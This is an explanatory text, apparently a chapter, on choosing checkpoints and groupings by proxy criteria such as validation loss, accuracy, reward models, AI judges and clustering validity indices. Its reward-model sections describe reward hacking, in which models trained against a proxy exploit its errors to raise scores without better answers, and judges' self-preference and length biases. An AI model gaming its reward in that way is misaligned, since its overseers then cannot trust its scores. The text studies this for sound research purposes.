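Chang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison on 12 of the runs with 1,024 distinct validation questions. The loss rule again gained nothing from more data, but this time it was only 0.10 points below the last checkpoint (interval −0.97 to +1.36). The accuracy rule's lead of 0.45 points over the loss rule was also uncertain (−0.10 to +1.00). In the commonsense runs, the loss rule was clearly below the last checkpoint, by 0.96 points (0.26 to 1.38), but more data may have helped it (+0.42, interval −0.22 to +1.13). Together, the experiments are good evidence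 that loss is a biased criterion for accuracy in small fine-tuning runs. They do not show that the bias is equally large everywhere, or that it explains the whole shortfall in each case.

Selection regret is the accuracy gap between the chosen checkpoint and the best one, whereas the shortfall is measured against the last checkpoint. In the 75 runs, the loss rule's choice was 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint, and the checkpoint that did best on the test questions was 0.97 points more accurate than the last. That would put the regret at 1.73 points, which is probably too high because luck on the test questions inflates the best checkpoint's lead.

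### A larger gap in agent fine-tuning

Choosing by loss did more harm in an experiment with *agents*, language models that work through a task in several steps and call tools such as a search engine. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on a much larger model's demonstrations. The small model learned to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, using up to four searches per question. After each pass through the training data, the researchers tested it on 3,000 held-out questions and computed its loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other tasks.

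In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the loss was lowest after the first epoch and rose from then on, but accuracy kept rising until the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points, with a median of 3.9.

These figures are slightly too high because the researchers measured the gap on the same 3,000 questions they used to identify the best checkpoint, but luck explains little of it. In the run with the 6.7-point gap, the agent answered 45.4% of the questions after the first epoch and between 51.1% and 52.1% after the third to seventh. The average of those five later checkpoints is 6.3 points above the first. Keeping the last checkpoint would have worked well here too. Over the 12 runs on full demonstrations, the last checkpoint was on average 0.3 points below the run's best, and in half of the runs it was the best or tied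 for best.

The gap is probably large partly because the loss is measured only in situations the larger model reached. The developer supplies the larger model's earlier searches and their results at every step, whereas in use the agent has to continue from its own searches, including the bad ones. The agent's growing confidence probably contributes too, since the loss jumped at the start of each new pass through the same demonstrations. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also cites Zhou and colleagues (2023), who saw perplexity rise during fine-tuning while the quality of the generated text kept improving.

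### When the criterion also ends training

In all these experiments, training ran to its planned end before anyone chose a checkpoint. Many developers instead use *early stopping*, which ends the run when the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. A criterion can then also fail by ending the run before training has produced the best checkpoint.

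Apicella and colleagues compared the two procedures on small networks for 26 tabular datasets and on a larger network for two image datasets. They trained each model with one of three losses and chose checkpoints either by one of those losses or by the metric that defined success. They allowed 20 epochs without improvement before early stopping. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test result fell below the best in the full run, as a percentage of that best.

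The ranking of the criteria reversed in several settings. One was the tabular data with *macro-F1* as the target and *cross-entropy*, the negative log-likelihood of the correct class, as the training loss. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. When the researchers chose among all checkpoints by macro-F1 on the validation set, the gap was below 17% in 95% of runs, compared with below 31% for cross-entropy. With early stopping, these bounds were 43% for macro-F1 and 34% for cross-entropy.

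A plausible explanation is that macro-F1 changes only when the model's answer to some example changes. On a small validation set, it can stay the same for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and the stopping rule did not count a tie as an improvement. The loss changes with every small shift in probability, so using it as the criterion is less likely to end the run too early. On the tabular data, the loss function used in training was the best of the compared early-stopping criteria for macro-F1 and one other metric, and this was true for all three losses. It was not true for accuracy or for the images. Chang and colleagues cite the study as evidence for using loss, but its results support using the training loss function mainly when the criterion also decides when training ends.

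The image results also suggest that much of the trouble with cross-entropy came from its unlimited penalties for confident mistakes. C-Loss, one of the three losses, limits the penalty for any single mistake. When the researchers trained with cross-entropy and chose among all checkpoints, the gap in accuracy in 95% of runs was below 18% with cross-entropy as the criterion, below 1.6% with C-Loss, and below 1.8% with accuracy itself. On the tabular data, however, C-Loss did worse than cross-entropy in the same comparison (19% against 12.5%), so limiting the penalty does not always help.

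### When more training follows

Fine-tuning a language model on worked examples is often followed by further training, such as *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model tries each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The target quality of a fine-tuned checkpoint is then the accuracy of the model after reinforcement learning.

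Accuracy after fine-tuning can be a poor proxy for accuracy after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, put hundreds of models through both stages and tested them on seven sets of maths problems. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. With a Mistral model, repeating the fine-tuning data kept raising accuracy after fine-tuning for up to four epochs, but accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Models fine-tuned on the shortest worked examples learned quickly and scored well after that stage, but then gained less from reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on a random selection.

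In experiments by Kang and colleagues, held-out loss after fine-tuning predicted how models would rank after reinforcement learning better than accuracy did. They fine-tuned each model on different amounts of one dataset for different numbers of epochs. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.94 with loss and 0.75 with accuracy for the Llama model, and 0.90 and 0.78 for the Mistral model. Extra epochs raised accuracy after fine-tuning, but eventually they also raised the loss, and models with a high loss had less left to gain from reinforcement learning. A developer who plans further training can therefore use a rise in loss as a warning, even though it misleads a developer who wants the best fine-tuned model.

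The same experiments support another predictor, *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a success rate of 1.6%, but its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 69%. This matters for reinforcement learning because the method Kang and colleagues used makes progress on a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. Pass@64 predicted the ranking about as well as loss did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. It also worked for comparing models fine-tuned on different datasets, where Kang and colleagues considered loss unusable. Loss on a validation set from one dataset favours models trained on similar text. All of this evidence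 comes from maths problems, and the correlations exclude the study's Qwen models because their final results hardly differed.

*Preference training*, another common second stage, uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the model favour the better kind. Training starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint and also uses it as the *reference model*, to measure how far the new model has moved. Developers commonly use the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that it is often a poor choice. They attribute this to a conflict between the two stages, since fine-tuning rewards imitating the reference answers while preference training requires the model to tell better answers from worse ones. Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how well a checkpoint fits the preferences before preference training begins. It raised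 the share of comparisons won by the final model's answers, adjusted for length, by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines, which is about the same as a rise from 10% to 16.8%.

### Where loss remains a sound choice

Even with only 32 validation examples, the accuracy rule in the maths runs chose checkpoints that were 0.44 points better than the loss rule's (0.15 to 0.75), and the agreement rule's were 0.61 points better. Loss may be the better criterion with even fewer examples, because a steady criterion with some bias can beat an unbiased but noisy one, as Cawley and Talbot argued. It may also be better on tasks so hard that nearly every checkpoint scores zero and accuracy cannot separate them.

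The case for loss is stronger when the criterion is also used to decide when to stop training, at least for small classifiers like those on the tabular data. Loss is also useful for comparing fine-tuning runs on a single dataset before reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues recommend first discarding models that have both lower accuracy and higher loss than others, then ranking the rest by pass@k. Loss takes little enough compute to use as a filter, because the model processes each reference answer only once, whereas pass@64 requires at least 64 attempts at every problem.

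Loss is the natural criterion when the developer needs the probabilities themselves. In the example with ten yes-or-no questions, the late checkpoint assigns 99% probability to its answers but is right only 80% of the time, while the early checkpoint assigns 60% and is right 70% of the time. If a doctor uses these probabilities to decide whether to order another test, the early checkpoint, which has the lower loss, may well be the safer one.

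## Reward models and AI judges as the criterion

Loss and exact-match accuracy both require reference answers. A request to explain a contract in plain words has no single correct answer, and two good explanations may share almost no sentences. But people can usually say which of two explanations they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such choices to score responses.

### From preferences to scores

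The developer first collects comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developer then takes a language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and trains it so that its numbers agree with the labelers' choices. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ as

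$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Over $M$ comparisons, in which labelers preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$, training lowers

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log P(y_i^+ \succ y_i^-).$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if the model scores it one point lower.

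The loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model could score every answer to one prompt three points higher than every answer to another, and the loss would be the same. To rank checkpoints, the developer therefore has all of them answer the same $n$ prompts and compares their mean scores,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_j, y_{ij}),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the answer of checkpoint $i$ to prompt $j$. Any constant that belongs to a prompt then cancels out.

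Scoring each checkpoint on more prompts (a larger $n$) reduces the noise in its mean score but does not change the reward model. Training the reward model on more comparisons (a larger $M$) usually improves it and so can reduce criterion bias, but it cannot remove a bias in the labelers' own choices. If labelers tend to prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on more of their comparisons will reproduce that preference more exactly.

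### How OpenAI used a reward model in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that the contractors had written. They trained these supervised models for 16 epochs and tried several learning rates for each model size.

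The supervised models "overfit on validation loss after 1 epoch", but further training still improved both their reward-model scores and the labelers' ratings. The researchers therefore chose the final models by their reward-model score on validation prompts, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

The models chosen in this way served as a baseline for judging InstructGPT. InstructGPT itself started from separate supervised models, which the researchers trained for only two epochs, mixing in some text of the kind used to train GPT-3 originally. They picked the learning rate for these models by low validation loss. The case therefore supports using reward-model scores to predict which finished model people will prefer, but not to choose the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

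Two conditions favoured the reward model here. It was trained on the choices of the same group of contractors who later rated the models, which kept the proxy close to the target, and none of the supervised models had been trained to score highly on it. To test how much the shared labelers mattered, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices of the others. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

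The researchers used the same criterion to choose checkpoints for rival models that they fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. On FLAN, the score levelled off after about 400,000 training examples, and they kept the checkpoint trained on 896,000. Once the score levels off, the checkpoints' scores are so close that a small error can change which one is chosen.

### A bias towards longer answers

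Suppose that a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, whether or not the words are useful. Checkpoint A writes answers with an average quality of 6.0 and a length of 200 words. Checkpoint B's answers have a quality of 5.7 and a length of 300 words. Their expected scores are

$$S_A = 6.0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7.0, \qquad S_B = 5.7 + 0.5 \times 3 = 7.2.$$

A is better, but B has the higher expected score at any sample size. A can win only by luck, and adding prompts makes that less likely. If the scores of single answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, B wins 68% of the time with 25 prompts, 83% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

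An extra 60 words would cancel A's lead in quality. In this example the developer could subtract 0.5 points per 100 words and choose correctly, because the size of the bias is known. With a real reward model, the developer has to estimate the bias. Longer answers are often also better, so the developer needs gold labels for some of the answers to separate the bias from real quality.

The problem also occurs in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, models trained against a reward model wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. OpenAI had told the labelers who rated its final models that answers should not be "overly long or rambling".

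### What happens under stronger selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how strongly one can select answers by a reward model's scores before the selected answers get worse. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or *gold*, reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of them.

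They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-$N$*, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores guide changes to the model's weights. To measure how far either method moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

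where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the probability after optimisation. For best-of-$N$ it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the average gold reward followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gold reward rises with $d$ to a peak, then falls. For best-of-$N$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The table shows the curve for invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, with gold reward in standard deviations.

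| Answers per prompt, $N$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it still fit for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

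Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold reward and weakened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao, Schulman and Hilton name as their main limitation that the experiments leave out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want.

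They found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, comparisons carry no information about answers that do not appear in them. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, so the developer can at best find the best of those. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm. On this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise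 the attainable gain by about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached under best-of-$N$, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well (99.0%), and they could show that the square root fitted better only for the larger proxies. The labels again came from a model instead of people, so these results also leave out biases that human labelers share.

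### Why one choice among ten is mild, and when it still goes wrong

Choosing a checkpoint involves much less selection than these experiments. Picking the best of ten answers to each of 200 prompts allows $10^{200}$ outcomes, while picking one of ten checkpoints allows ten. Selecting a checkpoint instead of drawing one at random changes the distribution of the whole set of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\log 10$, or 2.3, however many prompts there are. Best-of-10 adds 1.4 for each prompt. A developer who chooses among ten checkpoints is therefore unlikely to come across rare answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model, unless one of the checkpoints already produces them regularly. Ordinary differences between checkpoints, such as the extra 100 words in B's answers, can still bias the choice.

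The case is different if the same reward model supplied the reward during training. Reinforcement learning makes many changes to the weights, each intended to raise the score, so the candidates have already been through strong selection before the developer compares them. Suppose gold reward follows the reinforcement-learning curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and the developer saves ten checkpoints at intervals of 0.5 from $d = 0.5$ to $d = 5$. The fifth has the highest gold reward, 1.35. But in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who chooses by that score keeps the tenth checkpoint, whose gold reward is 0.98. The selection regret is 0.38, compared with an average of 0.20 for a checkpoint drawn at random.

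PragReST scored its checkpoints on new prompts, which guards against luck and memorised questions. But a checkpoint that has learned to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers will do so on new prompts as well.

Selecting with a different reward model helps if its errors are different. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) report in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising a language model for one reward model did not improve its score from another trained on the same data, so a second reward model can reveal some of the false progress. Developers can also collect comparisons of the language model's current answers during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate from their formula that dividing a run into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward, on the untested assumption that the constants stay the same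 in every round.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can also score the candidates with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case), and the mean minus a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores (uncertainty-weighted).

Suppose three reward models give checkpoint C scores of 7.0, 7.1 and 6.9, and checkpoint D scores of 8.0, 7.6 and 6.0. D wins on the mean, 7.2 to 7.0, but C wins on the lowest score, 6.9 to 6.0. C also wins under the uncertainty-weighted rule if the penalty is half the variance. If all three models instead reward D's confident style and give it 7.9, 8.0 and 7.8, D wins under every rule, because the models' scores for it barely differ.

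In the 2023 experiments, which again used a large reward model as the gold standard, an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. Under best-of-$N$ with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, gold reward did not decline with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it did with the mean when there was 25% label noise. Under reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained against a single reward model, they had found such a penalty no more useful than stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

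Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also came from separate pre-training runs. Both did better than a single reward model, and separate pre-training helped more. But because all the members made similar mistakes, even these ensembles left several kinds of reward hacking in place, where the language model exploits errors in the score. Gold-standard experiments may understate this problem, since the gold model's labels lack the habits that human labelers share.

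Training several large reward models is expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper ways to build an ensemble. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on top of one shared network reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such layers resisted reward hacking less well than ensemble members with small trainable additions inside the network, so it is unclear how much of the network the members can share. A developer who only has to score ten checkpoints can avoid the question by using existing reward models built on different pre-trained models. This is also closest to the variation that Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful.

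### Whether accuracy shows that a reward model is useful

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the same order as people do. But a reward model with higher accuracy can be worse at ranking checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint A's answer is better than checkpoint B's on 60% of prompts. A reward model that gets 30% of pairs wrong at random scores A's answer higher on 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so with enough prompts it ranks A first. A second reward model gets only 15% of pairs wrong, but every error favours B. It scores A's answer higher on only 45% of prompts and so ranks B first, even though its accuracy is 85% and the first model's is 70%.

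Wen and colleagues used their ten reward models to test how well accuracy predicts usefulness. They optimised a language model against each proxy and against whichever model served as the gold standard, then calculated the share of the possible gain in gold reward that each proxy produced. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-$N$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different gains.

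A reward model's accuracy predicted the gain better when the test covered the same kind of prompt. For best-of-$N$ on maths, the gain had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths pairs and 0.29 with accuracy on chat pairs. Under reinforcement learning, the gain on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on maths pairs. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during that training.

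*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead if the benchmark's answers differ greatly from those of the model in training. Wen and colleagues' results only weakly support this concern. When they built their test from that model's own answers, the correlation rose slightly for reinforcement learning, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-$N$, from 0.75 to 0.64. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two helped a little under both methods.

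None of these figures comes from choosing among checkpoints. Accuracy may predict more there, because it predicted more under best-of-$N$ than under reinforcement learning, and best-of-$N$ changes the answers less. A direct test would be to check whether the reward model ranks checkpoints from a few past runs in the same order as people already have.

### Scoring only the questions the model finds hard

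Reinforcement learning already produces a reward for every training answer, and some researchers have tried to use these rewards to select checkpoints. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) proposes using only the questions on which the model was least certain. It measures uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, as validation loss does, but computes it on the model's own answer instead of a reference answer.

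The model writes eight answers to each training question. To score a checkpoint, the method takes the questions from the previous 100 training steps, averages the uncertainty over the answers to each one, and keeps the few per cent of questions with the highest average. The checkpoint's score is the mean reward on those questions. This needs no validation set and almost no extra computation.

The researchers trained three small language models on each of three sets of maths problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four other sets of maths problems. This gave 12 combinations of model and test for each training set. Their method was best or tied for best in 6 of the 12 for the first training set, 9 for the second and 5 for the third. Choosing by reward on a validation set won none of the 12 on one training set.

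These counts make the method look stronger than the differences in accuracy do. Averaged over all 36 results, the checkpoints it chose were 1.2 points more accurate than the last one. The lead was 2.8 points on AMC 2023, a test of only about 50 problems, and 1.5 points on MATH-500. But Nguyen and colleagues had used MATH-500 to decide what percentage of questions to keep. The average lead on the other two tests was 0.2 points.

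With eight questions per step and a cutoff of 3%, the criterion scores each checkpoint on only about 24 questions. These differ from one checkpoint to the next, so differences in difficulty do not cancel out. The model's own confidence determines which questions count, so a question that a checkpoint gets confidently wrong can be left out of its score. The experiments used rewards for correct maths answers and models of at most about a billion weights. With a learned reward model, the same procedure would inherit that model's biases, which the candidates would already have been trained to exploit.

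### AI judges

A developer can use an AI judge instead of training a reward model. The judge receives the prompt, one or more answers and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a ranking. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) cites earlier findings that such judges favor answers in certain positions (*position bias*), longer answers (*verbosity bias*) and their own output (*self-preference*).

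A developer can deal with position bias by shuffling the answers. If checkpoint A always came first, the bias would favour A however many answers the judge compared. In a random order, the bias favours each checkpoint equally often, and the noise it adds shrinks with more examples. Shuffling does not reduce verbosity bias, which works like the length bias of a reward model. Self-preference could distort a choice between checkpoints if the developer fine-tunes on text written by the judge model, because later checkpoints would then probably resemble the judge more closely and could score higher for that reason alone.

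Xu, Li and Salas used an AI judge to choose among checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images. The judge first scores each answer separately to remove the clearly inferior checkpoints. It then ranks the answers of four to six checkpoints side by side, and finally compares the closest candidates in pairs.

The researchers repeated the selection on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples from a set of about 2,400. When the judge scored answers separately, the consistency of the top choice across subsets was only 0.38. It rose to 0.82 when the judge ranked answers side by side, and to 0.89 with pairwise comparison. Separate scores were often too close to distinguish good checkpoints. For an image of an illegible table, for example, two checkpoints gave similar, plausible interpretations and received 0.92 and 0.88. When the researchers removed images with illegible text, the share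 of checkpoint pairs that changed order between subsets fell from 32.5% to 11.2%.

They also tried replacing the mean score with one based on percentiles,

$$S = P_{50} - \beta(P_{50} - P_{20}) + \gamma(P_{80} - P_{50}),$$

where $P_{50}$ is a checkpoint's median score and $P_{20}$ and $P_{80}$ are the scores below which 20% and 80% of its answers fall. The second term penalises checkpoints whose weaker answers are much worse than their typical ones. This made the ranking more stable than the mean did (0.85 against 0.76).

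All these figures measure consistency, and a judge that always prefers the longer answer would also be highly consistent. Xu and colleagues conclude that their full procedure agrees best with human judgment, but their tables report how stable the rankings were, not how often people agreed with them.

Under the procedure, people compare two checkpoints only when repeated sampling leaves their order in doubt. This is a sensible way to use scarce human labels against noise, but it doesn't catch a judge that is consistently wrong. In the example of length bias with 1,000 prompts, B would beat A in nearly every sample, so nobody would be asked to compare their answers.

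## Clustering validity indices and the groupings they favour

Reference answers, human preferences and the instructions to an AI judge all give some information about what a good output looks like. In cluster analysis, the analyst has only the data. For example, a botanist might want to sort several hundred plants into groups, or clusters, by their measurements when nobody has identified the species.

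The best-known clustering method, *k-means*, requires the number of groups $K$ in advance. It begins with $K$ starting centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Changing $K$, the starting centres or the method can change the grouping, so the analyst has to choose among groupings as a developer chooses among checkpoints. $K$ is a hyperparameter, each grouping is a candidate, target quality is how closely a grouping matches the one the analyst is looking for, and the proxy criterion is a validity index.

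Most validity indices reward separation between groups as well as closeness of points to their group's centre. The analyst can't choose a grouping by closeness alone, because the distances to the centres shrink as the number of groups grows and reach zero when every point is its own group.

### Four classic formulas

For each point $i$, the *silhouette* compares the mean distance $a_i$ from $i$ to the other points in its group with the mean distance $b_i$ from $i$ to the points in the nearest other group.

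$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The index is the average of $s_i$ over all points. It lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

The *Davies–Bouldin index* uses the average distance $r_k$ from the points of group $k$ to their centre, and the distance $d_{kl}$ between the centres of groups $k$ and $l$.

$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{l \neq k}\frac{r_k + r_l}{d_{kl}}$$

For each group, the formula picks out the neighbour that is hardest to tell apart from it. Lower values are better.

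The *Calinski–Harabasz index*, also called the variance ratio criterion, works with squared distances. Let $W$ be the sum of squared distances from the points to their group centres, and $B$ the sum of squared distances from those centres to the overall mean, counted once for every point in the group. With $n$ points,

$$CH = \frac{B/(K-1)}{W/(n-K)}.$$

Higher is better. The two divisors offset some of the advantage that extra groups would otherwise have.

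The *Dunn index* is the smallest distance between two points in different groups, divided by the largest distance between two points in the same group. Higher is better here too. Since it depends on only two pairs of points, one stray measurement can change it greatly.

### Two rows or two columns

Suppose a botanist has 200 plants from each of two species, one with four petals and the other with six. Half of each species grew in the shade and has leaves 10 millimetres longer than the rest. The botanist plots leaf length on the horizontal axis and number of petals on the vertical axis, measuring each from its smallest value. There are then 100 plants at each of the points (0,0), (10,0), (0,2) and (10,2). The true groups are the species, which form the two rows.

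In the row grouping, half of a plant's own group is 10 units away and the other half is at the same place, so $a$ is about 5. The plants in the other group are 2 or 10.2 units away, so $b$ is 6.1 and the silhouette is (6.1 − 5)/6.1 = 0.18. If the botanist groups by column instead, $a$ is about 1 and $b$ is 10.1, so the silhouette is 0.90. The table gives all four indices, first with leaf length in millimetres and then in centimetres.

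| Index | Rows, mm | Columns, mm | Rows, cm | Columns, cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Calinski–Harabasz (higher is better) | 16 | 9,950 | 1,592 | 100 |
| Dunn (higher is better) | 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With measurements in millimetres, all four indices lead the botanist to group the plants by sun and shade instead of by species. This error is entirely criterion bias, so more plants at the same four places would not correct it. Real measurements scatter a little, and a larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the two silhouettes, which are 0.18 for species and 0.90 for sun and shade. The gap in the Calinski–Harabasz index even grows with the sample. With 4,000 plants, the index is 160 for species and 99,950 for sun and shade.

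Changing the unit of leaf length to centimetres shrinks the horizontal gap from 10 to 1, and all four indices now favour the species, although the plants are the same. People often rescale every measurement to the same standard deviation as a precaution, but then the four places form a square and both groupings have a silhouette of 0.58. The formulas weight distance equally in every direction, so the botanist has to supply the information that petals matter more than leaf length.

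The example fixes the number of groups at two. If the botanist also chose the number by silhouette score, the result would be four groups, one for each place, with a perfect score of 1.

### Comparison with random data and with subsamples

The *gap statistic*, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, addresses the number of groups by asking how much $W$ would fall in data without any groups. The analyst generates random points spread evenly over the range of the real data, clusters them in the same way, and computes

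$$\text{Gap}(K) = \mathbb{E}^*[\log W_K] - \log W_K,$$

where $W_K$ is the value of $W$ with $K$ groups and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the random datasets. The usual rule takes the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least that of $K+1$ minus an allowance for random error. Unlike the four classic indices, the gap statistic can indicate that there is only one group. It compares numbers of groups, however, and not arbitrary groupings. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, left it out of their comparison for this reason. It would not rescue the botanist either, since the rows and the columns are both groupings into two and the columns have the smaller $W$.

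*Stability methods* instead measure how repeatable a clustering is. The analyst clusters many random subsamples, checks how often the same pairs of points end up together, and chooses the number of groups that gives the most consistent results. In the plant example, k-means with three groups is unstable because it has to join either the two left-hand places or the two right-hand ones, and which pair it joins varies by chance. With two groups, k-means run from several starting points finds the columns in practically every subsample, so the wrong answer is almost perfectly stable. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that this is a general problem. In large samples, stability depends mainly on whether the quantity that the algorithm minimises has a single best solution, which it can have even when the number of groups is wrong.

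### Preferences built into the formulas

Indices based on distances between points or to cluster centres favour compact, round, well separated groups. In *Central Description Length (CDL) Clustering Validation Index*, Shamsi and Beheshti (2026) clustered 4,800 points that form three concentric rings. They used DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough neighbours within a distance $\varepsilon$, and chose $\varepsilon$ by different indices. A value of 0.57 recovered the rings. The silhouette index selected 0.45 and the Dunn index 0.47, and both values broke each ring into many small, dense pieces. Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin both selected 0.87, which merged the two inner rings. A ring scores poorly on all four indices because its centre is empty and points on opposite sides are far apart.

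Some indices also favour a certain number of groups. To detect this, Simpson and colleagues ranked the groupings of each dataset by agreement with the known groups. They then compared this ranking with each index's ranking, separately for groupings with too few and too many groups. For CVNN, an index based on nearest neighbours, the rank correlation was 0.87 when there were too many groups and −0.42 when there were too few. An index that favours fewer groups regardless of quality would produce this pattern. The S_Dbw index showed the opposite pattern, with −0.32 for too many groups and 0.77 for too few. The Calinski–Harabasz index did well overall but sometimes failed in this way. On one dataset with two true groups in 200 dimensions, it ranked the groupings sensibly up to 13 groups, but beyond that its score improved with every group added.

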